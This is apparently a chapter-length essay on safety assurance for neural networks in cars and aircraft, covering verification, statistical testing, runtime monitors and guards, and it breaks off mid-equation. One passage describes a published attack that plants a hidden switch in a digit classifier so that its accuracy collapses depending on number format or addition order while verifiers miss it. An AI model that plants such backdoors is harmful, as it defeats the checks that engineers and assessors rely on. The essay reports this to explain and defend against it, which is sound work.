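A proof that a network classifies an image the same way when each of the image's values changes by at most ε rules out every adversarial example of that size around that image. Testing can't do this because there are too many variants to check. Even if ε is a single brightness step, an image with 150,528 values has about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ of them.

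But all of those variants show the same scene at the same instant. The proofs don't cover a wheelchair user at dusk unless one of the sampled images contains one. They don't even cover the next frame from the same camera. One set of competition problems replaces arbitrary pixel changes with real camera movements, but these are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 60 km/h with a camera that takes 30 frames a second moves about half a metre between frames.

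Proofs also fail for many of the images that engineers do sample. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically so that verifiers can prove them robust. One network, which sorts small photos into ten kinds of object, was right on 83.5% of the test photos. With ε at 2 steps out of 255, the best verifier could prove it robust on 66.0% of them, and about 7% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A similar network trained for changes of 8 steps was right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. A braking system with those scores would be useless, although recognizing street scenes is a different task from sorting these photos.

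The road sign networks in the table did worse, perhaps because their weights are restricted to +1 and −1 to save energy. The two versions that take the larger images classify over 95% of German signs correctly. Yet across 45 problems with three versions of the network, no tool proved any, and the best one found counterexamples for 36. In such a case, a verifier is still useful to an engineer for finding failures.

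### The program in the car and the network in the proof

Verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the chip in the car stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every step. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2²⁴, while the 64-bit format gives 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32 bits, and chips that do many additions in parallel may add in a different order from one run to the next.

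Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a switch, a unit whose weights perform a sum like the one above, so that its output depends on which format the computer uses. The altered network read 98.11% of the digits correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. The team also built switches that respond to the order of addition. With one of these, accuracy on the same graphics chip and software was 0.11% when the network processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

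The team then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks. All eight detected the easiest order-dependent switch to find, but none reliably detected the best-hidden one or the switch that depends on the number format. The best-hidden switch, however, did not activate in any of the computing set-ups the team tried.

Someone had to plant these switches. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny and matter mainly when an output lies very close to the edge of *Y*. An engineer who can bound the rounding error can guard against that by proving the property with some margin. Szász and colleagues say the gap would also close if the deployed program always did the same operations in the same order, because a verifier could then follow that order with the same precision and rounding. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has rounding errors that are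 easier to bound. A carmaker that installs one chip and one program in every car is in a fairly good position to do either, but it would have to verify the network with its weights already rounded for that chip.

A verifier can give a wrong verdict because it rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues used fast, inexact arithmetic and admitted that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee a correct result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to find inputs that expose wrong verdicts from two later verifiers. Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, including the winner, which made one error. The organisers' long-term goal is for each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check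 it. An assessor would want the same, since a small checker is easier to trust than a large verifier.

### Where a proof can cover everything

Defenders of verification can accept all of these limits and still cite ACAS Xu. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write properties that a pilot would understand and that cover whole regions of inputs, not just the surroundings of sampled points. They have something close to a full specification, because the lookup table gives the intended advice. A network of 300 units is also small enough for verifiers to finish checking.

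A proof covers every point within its range, while tests always leave gaps between the points they check. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If each encounter were a single point and the points were spread evenly over five inputs, they would cover only about 17 values of each input. The real coverage was better because an encounter passes through many points. The controller problems in the competition are the clearest example of what a proof can cover. Each problem includes every state the machine can be in within its limits, and three tools solved all 12.

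This approach mostly suits functions that conventional equipment already performs. Large commercial aircraft have to carry TCAS, an older collision avoidance system that also works from a few measurements of the other aircraft. Engine controllers likewise use tables to set ignition timing from a few measurements. The evidence for networks in such roles still comes from prototypes and competition problems, so the ACAS Xu proofs show what an applicant could offer a regulator but are not a precedent for approval. An applicant could also add a safety net around the network for situations the proofs don't cover.

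A condition such as "a person is between 10 and 20 metres away" can't be stated as a range of a camera network's inputs, because those inputs are pixels, and no pixel or simple combination of pixels measures distance. When a network takes distance as an input, "the other aircraft is between 1 and 2 kilometres away" is a range of that input. Faster verifiers won't solve this for cameras, because the condition still has to be stated before it can be checked.

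Some researchers put an image generator in front of the camera network so that a verifier can treat the two as a single network. In one set of competition problems, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the picture a camera would see. The camera network then estimates the distance from that picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance across a small range of all five inputs. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12.

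These proofs cover images that nobody has sampled. As with a simulator, though, they cover only images the generator can produce, in this case at 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. A counterexample may also result from an error in the generator, such as placing the vehicle at the wrong distance. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that, for learned components in open environments such as city streets, engineers should aim for guarantees about the probability of failure.

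## Estimating the risk from failures that nobody has found

An engineer can put an upper limit on a braking system's probability of failure without a list of its failure modes. She runs the system many times in realistic conditions, counts the failures, and calculates how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. Failures that nobody had thought of count as much as those that were expected.

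### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the system gets through *n* trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, the record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The engineer takes as her upper limit the value of *p* at which luck of this kind would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

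*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If a system has 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and no miss, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.03% of them, because a worse system would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of missing none.

For a catastrophic failure, such as the loss of flight control, aviation allows about one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion test hours without a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that such testing is infeasible for conventional software. They found that models that extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs also need too much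 testing. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view in the same year, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. That paper also notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, although the standard recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Testing for a rate of one failure in 10,000 trials is feasible because it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

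*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The times in the table are for 100 test cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
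|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occurs in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The first row applies the 3/*n* rule again and is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths during the test. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, even if the car was as safe as hoped. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. Injuries are common enough to measure, but a low injury rate doesn't establish a low death rate, because the rare failures that kill people may have nothing to do with the more frequent ones that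 cause minor injuries.

### Counting the types seen once

A long test usually turns up some failures, and the engineer may then want to know how likely the next drive is to show a type that isn't in her table. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

chance of a new type on the next trial ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of trials)

Suppose a type of failure occurs in a share *p* of all drives. The chance that it does not appear in *n* drives and then appears on the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* drives is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second chance by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which for a rare type is nearly equal to the first. This holds for every type and so for their sum, which means the engineer can estimate the total chance of a new type on the next drive by dividing the number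 of types seen exactly once by *n*, without knowing any value of *p*.

If 12 failure types have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 drives, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. A fleet of a thousand cars that each make three drives a day would, at first, have three or four drives a day with a failure that is missing from the table. She can't tell from this figure how many types are still hidden or how much harm they would do. There could be one type that affects 0.12% of drives, or a thousand that each affect one drive in 830,000.

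The estimate also depends on when two failures count as the same type. Suppose five of the 12 were misses of someone with a wheelchair, a pushchair, a scooter, a bicycle and a shopping trolley. If the engineer groups these as "misses people with wheeled objects", that type has appeared five times, so only seven types have appeared exactly once and the estimate falls to 0.07%. She could also group every miss under "misses a person", which would bring the estimate to zero after two misses. If she treated every failure as unique, the formula would give the ordinary failure rate. She has no way to calculate which grouping is right. She should at least write down her rule for grouping before she looks at the results, so that she can't choose the one that gives the lowest estimate.

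Even with a sensible grouping, an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the table is complete. The formula gives exactly zero if every type has appeared at least twice, but a failure that affects one drive in a million has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 drives. A safer procedure is to freeze the table and then make another 10,000 drives. If none of them shows a failure that the table leaves out, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% per drive on the chance of an unlisted failure, with 95% confidence. As with any other test, ruling out much rarer failures would take far more drives.

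### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The calculations so far use only the test record. That seems wasteful, since engineers have other reasons to think a car works before they put it on the road. Bayesian inference lets an engineer start from what she already believes about the failure rate and update it with the test results. She usually has to state a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend one, and a convenient prior can make the system look safer than the evidence warrants.

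An engineer can use conservative Bayesian inference without specifying a complete prior. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) lists the kinds of partial knowledge the method can use. The engineer might be able to defend a limit on the average failure rate she expects, or a degree of confidence that the rate is below some value, that the system never fails, or that it would pass a certain number of tests. Many complete priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result.

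For example, suppose she needs to show that the braking system fails in at most one encounter in 10,000 (*q* = 0.0001). Before any testing in use, she has confidence *θ* that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 (*ε* = 0.00001). In the worst prior that fits, all of *θ* sits at exactly *ε*, and the rest sits just above *q*, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* trials without a failure, her confidence that the system meets the requirement is

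*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The 3/*n* rule requires 30,000 trials, though its 95% is the minimum chance that an unacceptable system would fail at least once in those trials, rather than a degree of belief that the system is acceptable. Good earlier evidence can therefore cut the testing by more than two thirds, while weak evidence makes this method require more trials than the 3/*n* rule. The engineer's prior confidence must also be in a failure rate lower than the required one. If she is 90% confident only that the rate is below the required one in 10,000, the worst prior puts acceptable systems just below that rate and unacceptable ones just above it. Clean trials can't distinguish between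 them, so no number of trials will raise her confidence above 90%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on proofs of local robustness. In their illustration, the possible inputs form a line, and a verifier has proved that the network's answer stays the same within a short stretch around each tested input. If the stretches together cover 99% of the line, and all parts of it are equally likely in use, the network can fail on at most 1% of inputs. The engineer then sets *θ* according to how far she trusts the verifier and the assumption that every input in a stretch has the same correct answer. This works on a line, but the camera network's images have about 150,000 values, so the verified neighbourhoods would cover almost nothing of what the camera sees, and the limit would be close to 100%. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody has a firm way to turn other evidence from development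 into such a number, and they expect that engineers will have to rely on expert judgement.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way with colleagues. They considered this approach more realistic than counting miles alone, but found that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on one's initial confidence.

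### From a fault tree to a requirement for the network

An engineer can use these methods to work out what a test record proves about a system, but she also needs to know how well the network inside it must perform. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calculates this for an aircraft braking system in which a network detects "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. Here the system only warns the pilots, who should be watching for the signs anyway, so a failure counts as minor and the tolerated rate is one per thousand flight hours. Pai uses a fault tree to assign part of that allowance to the network and the program that processes its outputs, which together may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

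The network gets 12 images in which to find the sign, and the program reports it if at least 6 of them show a detection. It therefore fails when 7 or more are misses. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability *m*, independently of the other images, the chance of failure is

Σₖ C(12, *k*) · *m*ᵏ · (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. At *m* = 0.124 this equals the permitted 0.0002. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 0.00005. So a network that misses one image in ten would become a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

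To check the 0.1, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how many independent samples are enough to bring a measured average within a tolerance *t* of the true one, except with probability *α*:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*α*) / (2*t*²)

He sets *t* to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and *α* to 0.001. This gives 26,393 images, which a development team could collect.

Lohn had reached a very different requirement in 2020. He also started from aviation's lowest level, one failure per thousand hours, but assumed that the network processes ten images a second and that every wrong answer is a failure. At 36,000 images an hour, the network can be wrong on only about 3 images in 100 million. The best networks for classifying ImageNet photos were wrong on more than 1% of them, even when the images were much like their training data. Networks have improved since then, and finding a person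 is easier than telling many kinds of object apart, but an error rate of 1% would have to fall by a factor of more than 300,000. Lohn concluded that poor reliability is a more immediate problem for AI than the difficulty of testing.

Pai's network is allowed to be wrong over three million times as often as Lohn's for nominally the same level of safety. This is partly because an aircraft passes only about two such signs per flight. The rest of the difference comes from allowing 6 of the 12 images to be wrong, which is justified only if a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely.

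### Twelve images of the same sign

Successive images from a moving camera show almost the same scene. If a sign is faded or half hidden, or if the network has never learned to recognise that kind of sign, the network is likely to miss it in all 12 images. Suppose this happens with one sign in a hundred. The network's miss rate per image could still be below 10%, but the system would fail for 1% of signs, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

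ONR gives some evidence that people get lost in this way. In a benchmark of videos with 759 pedestrians, the tracking program with the highest overall accuracy missed about 24% of their appearances in individual frames. If these misses had been independent, hardly any pedestrians would have been missed in most of their frames. Yet the program lost 21.9% of them for more than 80% of the time they were in view. The benchmark is old and current programs do better, but misses tend to persist because whatever makes a person hard to see in one frame is usually still there in the next.

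Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but replies that the formula only sets the requirements and that engineers must check them with real image sequences. This defends the requirement for the whole system but not the one for the network, because a network can meet the 0.1 requirement while the system fails far too often. Engineers can, however, test the system requirement directly. By the 3/*n* rule, 15,000 approaches to different signs without a failure would demonstrate a failure rate of at most 0.0002, regardless of how the images within each approach depend on each other. That much testing is feasible for a minor failure, but a catastrophic one would again require billions of hours.

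### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network has to withstand, such as glare up to a certain strength. They compare this to a speed limit, which also settles how much risk society accepts.

In the second stage, the developer takes an image that the network gets right, makes many randomly disturbed copies, and records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do after a standard mathematical adjustment, the developer can use the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, without having to observe such an error. The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for chance, all without needing access to the network's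 weights.

Their example is an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, with a limit of one failure per billion hours. They divide this limit among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs. They present the example as a proof of concept and don't report a measured failure rate or the number of images.

The developer would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images, according to the formula, to bring the margin for chance down to one in a billion with 99% confidence. Testing that many would take some 84,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and a formula made for rare events would reduce the number to a few billion. But the test measures failures per image, while the limit is set per hour. By Lohn's reasoning, a network that processes ten images a second could be wrong on only about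 3 images in 100 trillion to meet that limit.

Fitting a bell curve to the samples can't close this gap either. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, but a thousand samples usually reach only a little beyond three. A good fit in the middle is therefore weak evidence about the far end, where the failures are. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small collision avoidance networks in which the method came within 1% of the exact answer, and another on language models in which it gave 94.44% instead of 94.61%. These errors are small enough for many purposes, but the second is 1.7 million times the limit in their example.

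More samples wouldn't solve another problem, which is that the procedure starts only from images that the network already gets right. If the camera network misses a wheelchair user at dusk in clear conditions, the calculation excludes that image. The certificate measures how often a disturbance makes a correct answer wrong, but somebody has to list the disturbances first, so the result still depends on an incomplete list. The first stage seems most worth keeping. If an authority publishes an acceptable failure rate, it is possible to say whether a test was long enough, whichever statistical method the developer uses.

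### Trials that resemble real use

All of these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Test drives rarely are, because companies choose where and when to drive. The 3/*n* rule can be adjusted for some mismatch. If no situation is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the test rate, and the limit becomes 3*k*/*n*. With 10,000 encounters without a failure and *k* = 10, the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. But if a situation never came up in the test, no *k* is large enough, and the engineer can learn nothing about it from the test record. To state *k*, she also has to know how often situations occur on the road, including those that nobody has thought to count.

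For the 3/*n* rule, each trial should be a separate encounter rather than a single image. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers 10,000 of them in under six minutes, but someone who crosses the road in four seconds appears in 120 images and counts as only one trial. Zhao and colleagues mention a belief among researchers that dependence between successive trials hardly matters when failures are very rare, though they want it studied further. That belief is easier to accept for encounters on different streets than for consecutive images.

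It can still make sense to do the calculation as though every assumption held. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends this as a check on overoptimistic claims, because if there is too little evidence even when nothing changes and every mile is relevant, there is certainly too little in reality.

### What retraining does to the evidence

Test evidence covers only one set of weights, so strictly speaking *n* goes back to zero each time the team retrains the network. A carmaker that retrains every month and wants to show with 95% confidence, before each update, that its cars match the human death rate would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night without a death.

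If the cars recorded their images, the engineer can recover part of the evidence by running the new network on them, provided that the team didn't use them for training and someone has marked where the people were. This works well for checking whether the network detects people, but less well for testing the whole car, because once the new network brakes at a different moment, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the car would have encountered.

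After retraining, the engineer also has to redo the Good-Turing count by running the recordings again and recounting the types of failure seen once, because some old types will have disappeared and new ones may have appeared. In Pai's method, the fault tree and the requirement stay valid because they describe what the aircraft needs, but the miss rate has to be measured again. If the team used the 26,393 test images to decide how to retrain, it needs new images for that measurement. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after every material update, with new samples and the same limits. They point out that a program can do this automatically, which reduces the labour but not the number of samples needed.

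Conservative Bayesian inference keeps the most evidence when a network is replaced, because the engineer's prior rests partly on how the team works, which may not have changed. Zhao and colleagues also point to research on how an old system's record can support confidence in its replacement. To use that record, a reviewer needs a reason to believe that the new network is at least as good as the old one, and can't find one by reading the changed weights.

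## Limiting the harm when the network fails in an unlisted way

An engineer who can't list the camera network's failures can still decide what the car does after one. If the rest of the car keeps a wrong output from hurting anyone, the cause of that output matters much less, as does whether anyone expected it. The safety claim then depends on the system around the network. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht) goes further and argues that nobody can make a neural network safe on its own, because only a whole system is safe or unsafe. Guards are the parts of the system that limit, check or replace the network's output during use.

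### Limits on the output

The simplest guard is a rule in conventional code that the network cannot override. For example, a drone's software can block any command that would take the drone outside a permitted area.

In the braking system, a rule like this can limit the harm from false alarms, where the car brakes hard on an empty road and gets hit from behind. The engineer might allow full braking for only half a second unless a radar also detects something ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared for half a second cuts the speed by 4 metres per second, so a false alarm at 60 km/h slows the car to about 46 km/h instead of stopping it. The code also has to limit repeats, or a string of false alarms would stop the car anyway. This limit on lost speed holds for every image, including kinds nobody has thought of, and an assessor can check it by reading a short program and testing the brakes.

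According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), guards of this type are effective when the system can measure the relevant quantities and engineers can state the hazard precisely. The limit must also allow outputs that the system needs. If the camera network correctly reports a person but the radar does not, the cap lets the car continue at 46 km/h when it might otherwise have stopped.

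An output limit does nothing about the other hazard, a missed person, because a cap on braking can't make the car brake.

### A simple backup

If the network misses a person, the car needs a second way of deciding to brake. The backup could be a radar unit that brakes for any solid object in the car's path, without identifying it. The radar has to detect the object early enough for the car to stop. At 60 km/h, with half a second of delay, the car needs about 26 metres to stop. If the radar reacts only to objects within 15 metres, the car will still be travelling at about 47 km/h when it reaches them.

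The backup also needs a safe state to reach. Stopping is an option for a car but not for an aircraft in flight. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, written for ONR by outside advisers, says that recovery strategies depend heavily on the application, and mentions moving to a position of minimum risk or continuing with reduced performance. An emergency braking system can switch itself off and warn the driver, which leaves the car about as safe as one without the system.

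The backup with the best measurements holds the correct answer for every case in which the network is wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such backups for two simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. Both are modelled on early prototypes of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. These systems take their advice from lookup tables. The researchers say ACAS X's table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

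The researchers trained 40 small networks to reproduce the HCAS table and nine to reproduce the VCAS table. Each HCAS network takes the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading, and covers a grid of 53,792 combinations. Each VCAS network takes the difference in height, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft are closest, and covers 4,053,465 combinations. The researchers trained the networks on every grid point, without a separate test set, because the networks only had to memorise the tables.

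They then ran each network on every point of its grid and compared its advice with the table's. Wherever the two disagreed, they stored the point and the correct advice in a table of exceptions. In flight, a program checks whether the current situation is among the exceptions and uses the network only if the situation isn't listed.

| | HCAS (turn) | VCAS (climb or descend) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
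| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions, calculated from these figures | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the lookup table at every grid point, however poor the network is. Christensen and colleagues tried networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, and did best with 3 to 5 layers of about 50 to 100 units. The network's size affects only how many exceptions the system has to store. The VCAS networks fail at hundreds of thousands of points, but nobody has to sort those failures into modes or explain them. The researchers could find them all because the grid is finite and the table gives the right answer everywhere on it. By contrast, the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks covered only ten properties.

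The guarantee has gaps between the grid points. The system treats each situation as the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate. HCAS has 41 values for the bearing, so if they are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart. An earlier safety net by another team was proved correct over whole regions, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft already at their closest. HCAS also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots. A grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the results as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate of what a certified system would need. Advice also counts as "correct" if it matches the table, but the table itself could be wrong.

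### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Nobody has a table of correct answers for street scenes, so the camera network needs another warning that its output may be wrong. A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks inputs or outputs during use and triggers a safe response. Many monitors look for images unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists the usual responses as starting a safe fallback or alerting a user, and describes such detection as only one part of monitoring.

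Dario and colleagues distinguish monitoring for unfamiliar images from two other kinds of monitoring. An operating-domain monitor checks stated conditions, so the car could switch the braking system off above 60 km/h or in fog. It can't catch errors the network makes in permitted conditions. The other kind tries to predict whether the network will get a particular image wrong, even if the image is familiar.

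In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared the two approaches on everyday photographs from COCO. Without a monitor, YOLOv8, a network that draws boxes around objects, found 64.3% of the people in the photographs. Each monitor then rejected the images it rated unsafe, and the researchers measured the share of people YOLOv8 found in the rest. They set the monitors' thresholds to give a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary photographs.

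KNN, one of the standard methods, stores the numbers that the detector computes for each training image. For a new image, it measures the distance from that image's numbers to the fifth-closest stored set and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. GRAM and ViM also check the detector's numbers for unusual patterns.

| Monitor | People found, ordinary photographs | People found, rain, snow or fog | People found, average of six unusual kinds of picture |
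|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| KGFP, the researchers' own | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

The standard methods improved the result on ordinary photographs by about one percentage point. KGFP did far better because the researchers trained it on images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone. It uses a second network, DINO, which learned from photographs without labels. KGFP condenses the numbers from each network into a list of 64, *a* and *b*, and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

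*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Training pushes *s* towards 1 when the detector has found everyone and towards −1 when it has missed someone. The monitor accepts an image only if *s* is above 0.843. Two random lists of this length are almost always close to perpendicular, with *s* near 0, so an input that makes both networks produce essentially random lists should raise an alarm.

The rise from 64.3% to 84.5% implies that the rejected images contained at least 24% of all the people, and at least two thirds of those the detector had missed. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the accepted images, though many of them were probably too small or too well hidden to matter to a car. If the 5% false alarm rate carried over to a camera that takes 30 images a second, the monitor would raise one or two false alarms a second on a street where the network was working perfectly. The car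 could ignore brief alarms, but it would then react later to real ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues report that KGFP also beats the standard methods by large margins on unusual pictures, but its average is only 1.4 points above KNN's. On sketches, KNN and ViM both did better than KGFP. Training on known misses seems to have helped mainly with images similar to the training images.

A network can get a familiar-looking image wrong, because familiarity measures how closely the image resembles the training data, not what the network learned from them. Suppose a distant wheelchair user fills 1,000 of an image's two million pixels. KNN averages the detector's numbers over the whole image, which is nearly all ordinary street, so the image can still look familiar.

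New combinations of familiar features cause a similar difficulty. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) asks whether an input should count as unfamiliar if its features all occurred in training, but never together. For example, the training images may include wheelchair users at noon and pedestrians at dusk, but no wheelchair users at dusk. A monitor that rejects every new combination would reject many scenes that the network handles well. Valentin also notes that simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores, in which case no threshold separates them.

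### Several networks that vote

A second network might catch the first one's misses. The chance that both miss the same person is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If two networks each miss 1% of people and their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time. But if the second network also misses 30% of the people the first one misses, both miss 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3%. The second network then reduces misses by a factor of about three, instead of the hundred the engineer may have expected. The car also has to brake when either network reports a person, so if each raises a false alarm in 0.1% of images, the pair can raise one in up to 0.2%.

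A majority vote among more networks or sensors keeps false alarms down, but it also depends on their failures being independent. ONR's advisers calculate that five independent sensors, each of which finds 90% of objects, would find 99.1% by majority vote. If half of each sensor's misses came from a cause that affects all five at once, all five would miss the same 5% of objects, and the vote would miss about 5.1% instead of 0.9%. Adding more sensors of the same kind would not bring the miss rate below 5%.

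Two networks can share most of their errors. D'Amour and colleagues trained image networks that were wrong on about 24% of ordinary photographs, and two with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers on 16%. The two disagree whenever only one is wrong, so each was wrong alone on at most about 8% of the photographs. Both were therefore wrong on at least about 16%, which is two thirds of each network's errors. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 6%. These two had the same design and training data, so networks from separate suppliers may share fewer errors. More than one network also misclassified Szegedy and colleagues' altered digits, but those were deliberately altered to cause errors. Neither result measures how often two pedestrian detectors would be wrong together on a real street.

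Using different kinds of sensor should help with some causes of failure more than others. ONR's advisers expect rain to produce inconsistent errors, which the system can detect because the sensors disagree. If a kind of object was absent from all the training data, every sensor may miss it, leaving no disagreement to detect. The advisers want any claim of independence to be supported by evidence that identifies the possible sources of common errors and an argument for why they do not occur. Somebody also has to show that this list of sources is complete.

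### The case for simple guards

The computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that engineers must understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely, and that this is infeasible for AI. They would therefore trust the network as little as possible and surround it with a hierarchy of less complex systems, some conventionally engineered and highly assured. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they treat learned components as untrusted black boxes that other software must check from outside. They think that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy typically provides little credible assurance.

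There is a mathematical reason to prefer a simple guard to a second network. Bensalem and colleagues mention that engineers use the notion of "possible perfection" for critical software, meaning that a program may contain no faults. The notion can apply to a short conventional program, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that it can apply to a learned model, because its failures are too easy to find.

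Suppose the network fails in one encounter in 1,000, and an assessor is 99% sure that the guard has no faults. In the worst case, a faulty guard fails every time the network does. Whether the guard has a fault is settled before the car reaches the street, so a network failure in a particular encounter doesn't make a faulty guard more likely. The chance that both fail in an encounter is therefore at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The assessor has to justify the 99% figure, but doesn't need to know which failures the network and the guard have in common.

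This argument works for the cap on braking, but it is much harder to apply to a missed person, because the guard would have to detect that person. Dario and colleagues say that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. Radar can detect an object without one, but deciding whether the object is a child or a drain cover still requires perception. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for perception may itself need AI, and they want such checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating that reliability takes long statistical tests, and nobody can plausibly call a checker perfect if it is another neural network.

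A guard can avoid having to recognise people by treating every object as a person. Imagine a driverless version of the car that relies on a simple sensor with a range of 8 metres. With half a second of delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, its highest safe speed *v* satisfies

0.5*v* + *v*²/16 = 8

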